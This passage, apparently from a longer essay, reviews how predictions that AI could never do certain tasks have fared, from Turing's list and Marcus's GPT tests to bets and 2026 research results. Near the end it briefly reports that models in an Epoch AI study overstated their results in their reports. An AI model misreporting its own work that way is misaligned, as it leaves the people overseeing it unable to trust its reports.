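People scored higher on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination papers than on the 2024 papers, which suggests that the 2025 papers were, if anything, easier, but the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested scored lower on them. The 2024 papers had been online for longer, so the models may have trained on the answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because one year's questions might happen to suit people better than machines.

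The arithmetic for a passed test is similar to that for the ten failures. If the odds that the model has the ability are again even at the start, and there is a 40 percent chance that the test leaked into the training data, passing can't raise the probability of ability above 1/1.4, or about 71 percent. This limit holds however many questions the test has, because a model that memorized them would pass as easily as a capable one. New questions that weren't in the training data can raise the probability further.

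A model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, even if the test didn't leak into its training data. Kazemi and colleagues note that eight of the 23 hard BIG-Bench tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing gets half the questions in those tasks right. In a task about recognizing shapes from drawing instructions, the answer was always "triangle" when there were three commands to draw a line. When the researchers made a logic task harder by lengthening its expressions, a model kept scoring well because it treated each expression as a line of Python.

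The Python method is more general than the triangle trick. Evaluating an expression as code works for any expression of that type, while counting line commands would fail on most other drawings. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method should be judged by how general it is, not by whether a person would use it, and they call dismissing unfamiliar methods "mechanistic chauvinism". Kazemi and colleagues still had good reason to change the task, because they wanted to test many steps of reasoning and the Python method let the model skip them.

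The simplest protection is to use material that didn't exist when training ended. Hu and Levy took 222 of their test sentences from news articles published in one week of March 2023, after their models' training data had been collected. Open problems in mathematics offer similar protection.

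## How predictions that AI could never do something have fared

A failed test is evidence about the system that took it. Many critics have also predicted that no later system will ever do certain things, and anyone can check those predictions against new systems. How much the outcome proves depends on the prediction's exact wording and date, and on whether the critic meant one model or a whole way of building AI.

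### The list Turing collected

Turing (1950) listed sixteen things that people said no possible machine could ever do. They include having a sense of humor, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing "something really new".

Turing noticed that people rarely gave reasons for predicting that machines could never do something. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one narrow job and were useless for a slightly different one. Many of these limits came from a lack of memory. Machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare until shortly before he wrote. He compared the critics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English, so it's silly to learn French.

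In 1950, Alan Turing listed things people said a machine could never do, including making mistakes, learning from experience, using words properly and making someone fall in love with it. Computers now do the first three, and some people have fallen in love with chatbots. Other items, such as enjoying strawberries and cream, depend on whether a machine feels anything, so behavior can't settle them. Turing noted that describing how a machine could do one of these things seldom impresses anyone, because people find the method "really rather base".

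His own forecast was too optimistic. In the same paper, he predicted that in about fifty years, the average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling a computer from a person after a five-minute typed conversation. Language models reached that standard about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and a model at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person.

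### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

In early 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published tests of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. Asked to continue a story in which someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates with one cookie each, and wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. On a pilot benchmark Marcus designed, it got about 20.6 percent right.

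Marcus drew a conclusion about the whole approach from one model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. He treated the model as a test of John Locke's idea that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, and judged that "so far it has failed". He called the result a clear sign that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". This was advice rather than a prediction, and "so far" allowed that the result could change.

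That August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported similar failures in a model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran the prompts. In one prompt, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In its other continuations, someone saws a door in half to get a table through a narrow doorway, and a lawyer with stained trousers wears a bathing suit to court. GPT-3 also failed a puzzle about two girls buying a present, taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis. Marcus and Davis said the puzzle was still beyond AI language technology.

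They concluded that "GPT's fundamental flaws remain" and that GPT-3 had learned only correlations between words. They admitted that a different prompt could produce the right answer. When they turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 said the drink was safe. But they objected that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That's a good reason not to rely on GPT-3's answers, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-3 learned only correlations.

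Later models fixed most of these mistakes, and current assistants handle the trophy and grape juice examples correctly. About three years after the GPT-2 tests, Marcus accepted in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that "lots of individual mistakes" had been fixed, but he still thought the central flaw remained, which was the lack of a model of how things change over time.

Marcus made one prediction about GPT-4 that held up. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he expected the same, but he disagreed with Marcus about what such failures would show. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. Children who make such mistakes still grow up to reason as adults. Alexander argued that if each model does better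 than the last, the latest one's mistakes are no reason to think progress will stop short of human level. He also said he was close to 50-50 on whether scale alone would be enough.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in a 2022 letter that he doubted larger models would stop making such blunders. He added that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off what it could do. ChatGPT came out that November, and people soon used it for both tasks. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT.

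These successes don't refute another of Pinker's claims, that people don't learn language as GPT-3 does. GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. This is a good argument that the models' learning isn't human-like, but it doesn't show a limit on what they can do.

### The object on the table

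Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much more specific prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was therefore "never gonna learn about this".

The claim covers every system trained only on text, but not neural networks in general. LeCun thought text was inadequate data, but that networks might learn physical common sense from video and that intelligence might well be a kind of statistics. Marcus thought the network lacked the right built-in machinery. In the GPT-2 article, he had called it absurd to excuse the model for having no images, since people can understand a story from text alone.

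LeCun's prediction failed quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions easily a year later. DeepSeek's R1 also answers the question easily, and because it works only with text, it may be a fairer test than GPT-4, which could also take images as input.

Physics textbooks do discuss blocks resting on moving surfaces. Even if no text stated the fact outright, a model could work it out from other sentences, such as one in which someone bumps a table and the coffee spills. The full answer is slightly more complicated than LeCun's. An object stays put on the table only while friction can accelerate it as fast as the table, which requires

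a ≤ μg

where a is the table's acceleration, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the two surfaces grip. If μ is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 meters per second squared. Above that the object slides, which is how people whip a tablecloth out from under the plates. Many people have written about that trick.

The podcast is now available as text, so a fair test today needs a different object and different furniture. LeCun's broader belief, that text contains too little information for real intelligence, doesn't depend on this example. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* describes LeCun's company, AMI Labs, which builds models for physical systems such as factories and power grids. If those models can control machinery that language models can't, that will be better evidence for his view than the table example was.

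### Alexander's bet about pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when told to put the lipstick on the fox, it would put it on the astronaut. Scott Alexander guessed that a few months of research would solve most problems like this. A commenter called Vitor replied that these problems arose because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

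Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, gives the terms they agreed on. On June 1, 2025, the best image model would get five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
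- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

The model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

He claimed victory that September, and many readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge AI, had its raters look at the pictures, and they rejected two of Alexander's three successes. The llama's bell wasn't clearly on its tail, and the robot standing in for the farmer didn't look much like one. Alexander withdrew the claim. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives most of the later scores:

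| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, gave Imagen 3 a score of four out of five. GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern, whom Alexander and Vitor had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted an oddly colored basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor had underestimated what would be possible by 2025, though it took longer than the months Alexander had predicted.

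The bet's standard was lower than it sounds because a model had ten tries at each prompt and had to succeed on only three of the five prompts. GPT-4o did far better than it needed to, but a model that got only one picture in ten right would probably have won too. Such a model's chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, which gives it about a 77 percent chance of succeeding on three or more prompts.

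In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition, the skill of building a whole from its parts. He argued that developers might have trained on the five prompts, which had been public for three years. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked it to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. But he also reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That wasn't one of the five prompts, so memorizing them can't fully explain the model's success.

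Alexander found a similar limit when requesting a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder. Failures on crowded scenes may come from small errors adding up, as in Tower of Hanoi, rather than from a missing ability. However, a careful illustrator would check the drawing against the request and correct the mistakes.

The winning model, GPT-4o, differed from DALL-E 2 in design as well as size. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, while OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the language model itself. The result is evidence against commenters who said that AI would need something beyond language models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a bigger DALL-E 2 would have been enough.

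In the same article, Marcus made a new prediction that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. Anyone with access to an image generator will be able to check then whether they are.

### Predictions for 2029

Marcus had already set dates in May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as flexible as a person, by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

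1. watch a movie and accurately explain what is going on
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
5. turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered to bet $100,000, and he would lose if AI managed three of the five. He later clarified that a single system had to do it. Others raised the stake to $500,000 within a week, but Musk hadn't replied.

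The fifth prediction already looks close to failing. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed mostly minor errors in it. The prediction was about "arbitrary" proofs, which would include ones that no AI has tried, but few would be harder than this one.

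Marcus's prediction about the cook looks safest. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Marcus ordered his list from what most people find easiest to what takes the most expertise, but that order was a poor guide to which predictions would be proved wrong first.

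Some skeptical forecasts have done well. Marcus (2025) correctly predicted that there would be no AGI in 2025, while Musk had guessed that an AI smarter than any one person would exist by about the end of that year. By his own assessment, Marcus's seven predictions about GPT-4 from December 2022 also largely held for every model released in 2024, with one still undecided.

### New mathematics

The last item on Turing's list of things people said machines could never do was "something really new," and in 2026 that claim became very hard to defend. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your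 career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the main idea didn't come from the machine. But he and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI for their November proof that infinite speeds can occur with no outside force, which Terence Tao described in a blog post that month. Turing had asked how anyone can be sure that their original work didn't grow from a seed planted by a teacher, a fair question about both people and machines.

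A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared in November 2026. Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove this 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics, objected to how companies were using such problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which they published on September 11, argues that the companies' race to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solutions are only a proxy for its real goal, which is understanding.

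They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, so their statement doesn't support the claim that it can't. They are concerned about what mathematicians gain from a solution. If nobody has absorbed a proof, mathematicians may understand no more than before, which would be a loss even if the system that found the proof understood it perfectly.

### What current models still do badly

Finding a proof is unusual work because a computer can check every attempt. Models do worse when part of the job is deciding what counts as a good result.

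In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still fell short.

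This is good evidence of a gap, since these models could do much expert work in computing. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because many researchers try many ideas over the years and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. A single researcher starting with the same budget might also have failed to match it.

A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks taken from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying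 the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

An employee who did this would need a lot of supervision. But an average of 82 percent is strange for a system with no understanding of the work. It is easier to explain if the model can do most of the job but has poor judgment about when the job is finished.

*LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, by Marcus, cites a broader 2026 review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, which sorts failures by type of reasoning. Marcus takes it to show that reasoning models still have major problems everywhere the reviewers looked. The review should help developers decide what to fix, but because its purpose was to collect failures, the length of the list doesn't show how often models fail. Like the Apple puzzles, these failures are weak evidence about later systems.

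### Collins on scientific discovery

Harry Collins made his claim about science days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. The magazine's introduction to his essay says that AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery" unless it is involved with practicing scientists. Collins himself is more cautious. He answers "Not yet" when he asks whether anyone can build a machine that mimics people well enough to pass as one of them.

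Collins's main example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what he was looking for, and Collins thinks this was the harder part. He calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science because its researchers already agree on what exists and how the parts are related. A machine can therefore explore further than they have time to.

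Collins argues that human intelligence lies in groups rather than individual brains. No one person decides how English changes, for example. On this view, a scientist absorbs a specialty by living among specialists. Language models are so good because they learn from what such groups have written, but a group working on a new problem hasn't written about it yet.

Collins's own career suggests how much a person can learn about a field through talk alone. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves without doing any of their physics. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and none of the nine specialist judges could identify him as the outsider. An AI agent that reads a laboratory's messages and argues with its members every day also gets some of this immersion, so it isn't obvious that Collins's condition excludes machines.

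To count against Collins's claim, a discovery would have to start from messy observations, without anyone telling the AI system which ones mattered. The system would need to propose a new entity or distinction, perhaps with a new word for it, and specialists would need to adopt the idea because it helped them with their own experiments. Several such discoveries in fields that Collins had already classed as open would seriously undermine his claim.

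A field has to be classified before machines make discoveries in it. Otherwise, anyone could say after each discovery that the field had been closed all along. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. This would not contradict Collins, because he had already put molecular biology among the fields where machines could succeed. The example is also doubtful. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), CNN reported that a researcher considered the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

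### What a run of refuted predictions proves

After winning his bet, Alexander wrote that every time people had said AI could never do something without real understanding, AI had then done it with better pattern-matching. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only an AI success can settle a "never" prediction, because however long AI fails at a task, a later system might succeed. If critics had made a hundred such predictions and AI had refuted thirty, every settled prediction would count against the critics, even if the other seventy were all true.

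People also remember the most embarrassing mistakes, so they will remember "GPT 5000" longer than many duller forecasts that turned out to be right. Lists written before the outcome was known are better evidence, such as Turing's sixteen items, the five picture prompts and the failures that Marcus and Davis published. On each list, AI has since managed a good share of the items that can be judged by behavior. Still, critics mostly tested GPT-3 on things it could almost do, and progress on those may not predict progress on harder ones.

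This record seriously weakens the argument that because a model fails at something, systems of its kind always will. That argument was a poor guide for the grape juice and misplaced lipstick examples, as it had been when GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals". A critic who uses it again needs an additional reason to think the latest failure is permanent.

AI's past successes don't show that it will overcome the next supposed limit. Turing's warning about hasty generalization applies to optimists too, since those successes are also a small sample. Some limits will certainly remain, because Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

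An AI's success at a task can also show that the task required less than people thought. Alexander recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide chess was boring and choose to write poetry instead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it couldn't even play checkers. Hofstadter was wrong about what chess requires, but nobody concluded that Deep Blue had a mind. Solving an open mathematical problem is much better evidence of thinking, because no similar shortcut is known.

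The later systems also learned from more than text. Their successes are strong evidence against Harper's "will not", but much weaker evidence against the claim that predicting text alone is not enough. Of the failed predictions here, LeCun's tests that claim most directly.

Unlike claims that AI will never do something, forecasts with dates and numbers can turn out to be too high or too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most. He predicted a top score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,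 but models reached 94 percent by September.

Some of Todd's forecasts were about revenue, which doesn't measure thinking, and 18 months is a short time to judge anyone's view of AI. But his results are evidence against the idea that only enthusiasts make overconfident predictions. They don't show that enthusiasts are reliable. In 2015, Musk said truly self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account he said much the same every year until 2022.
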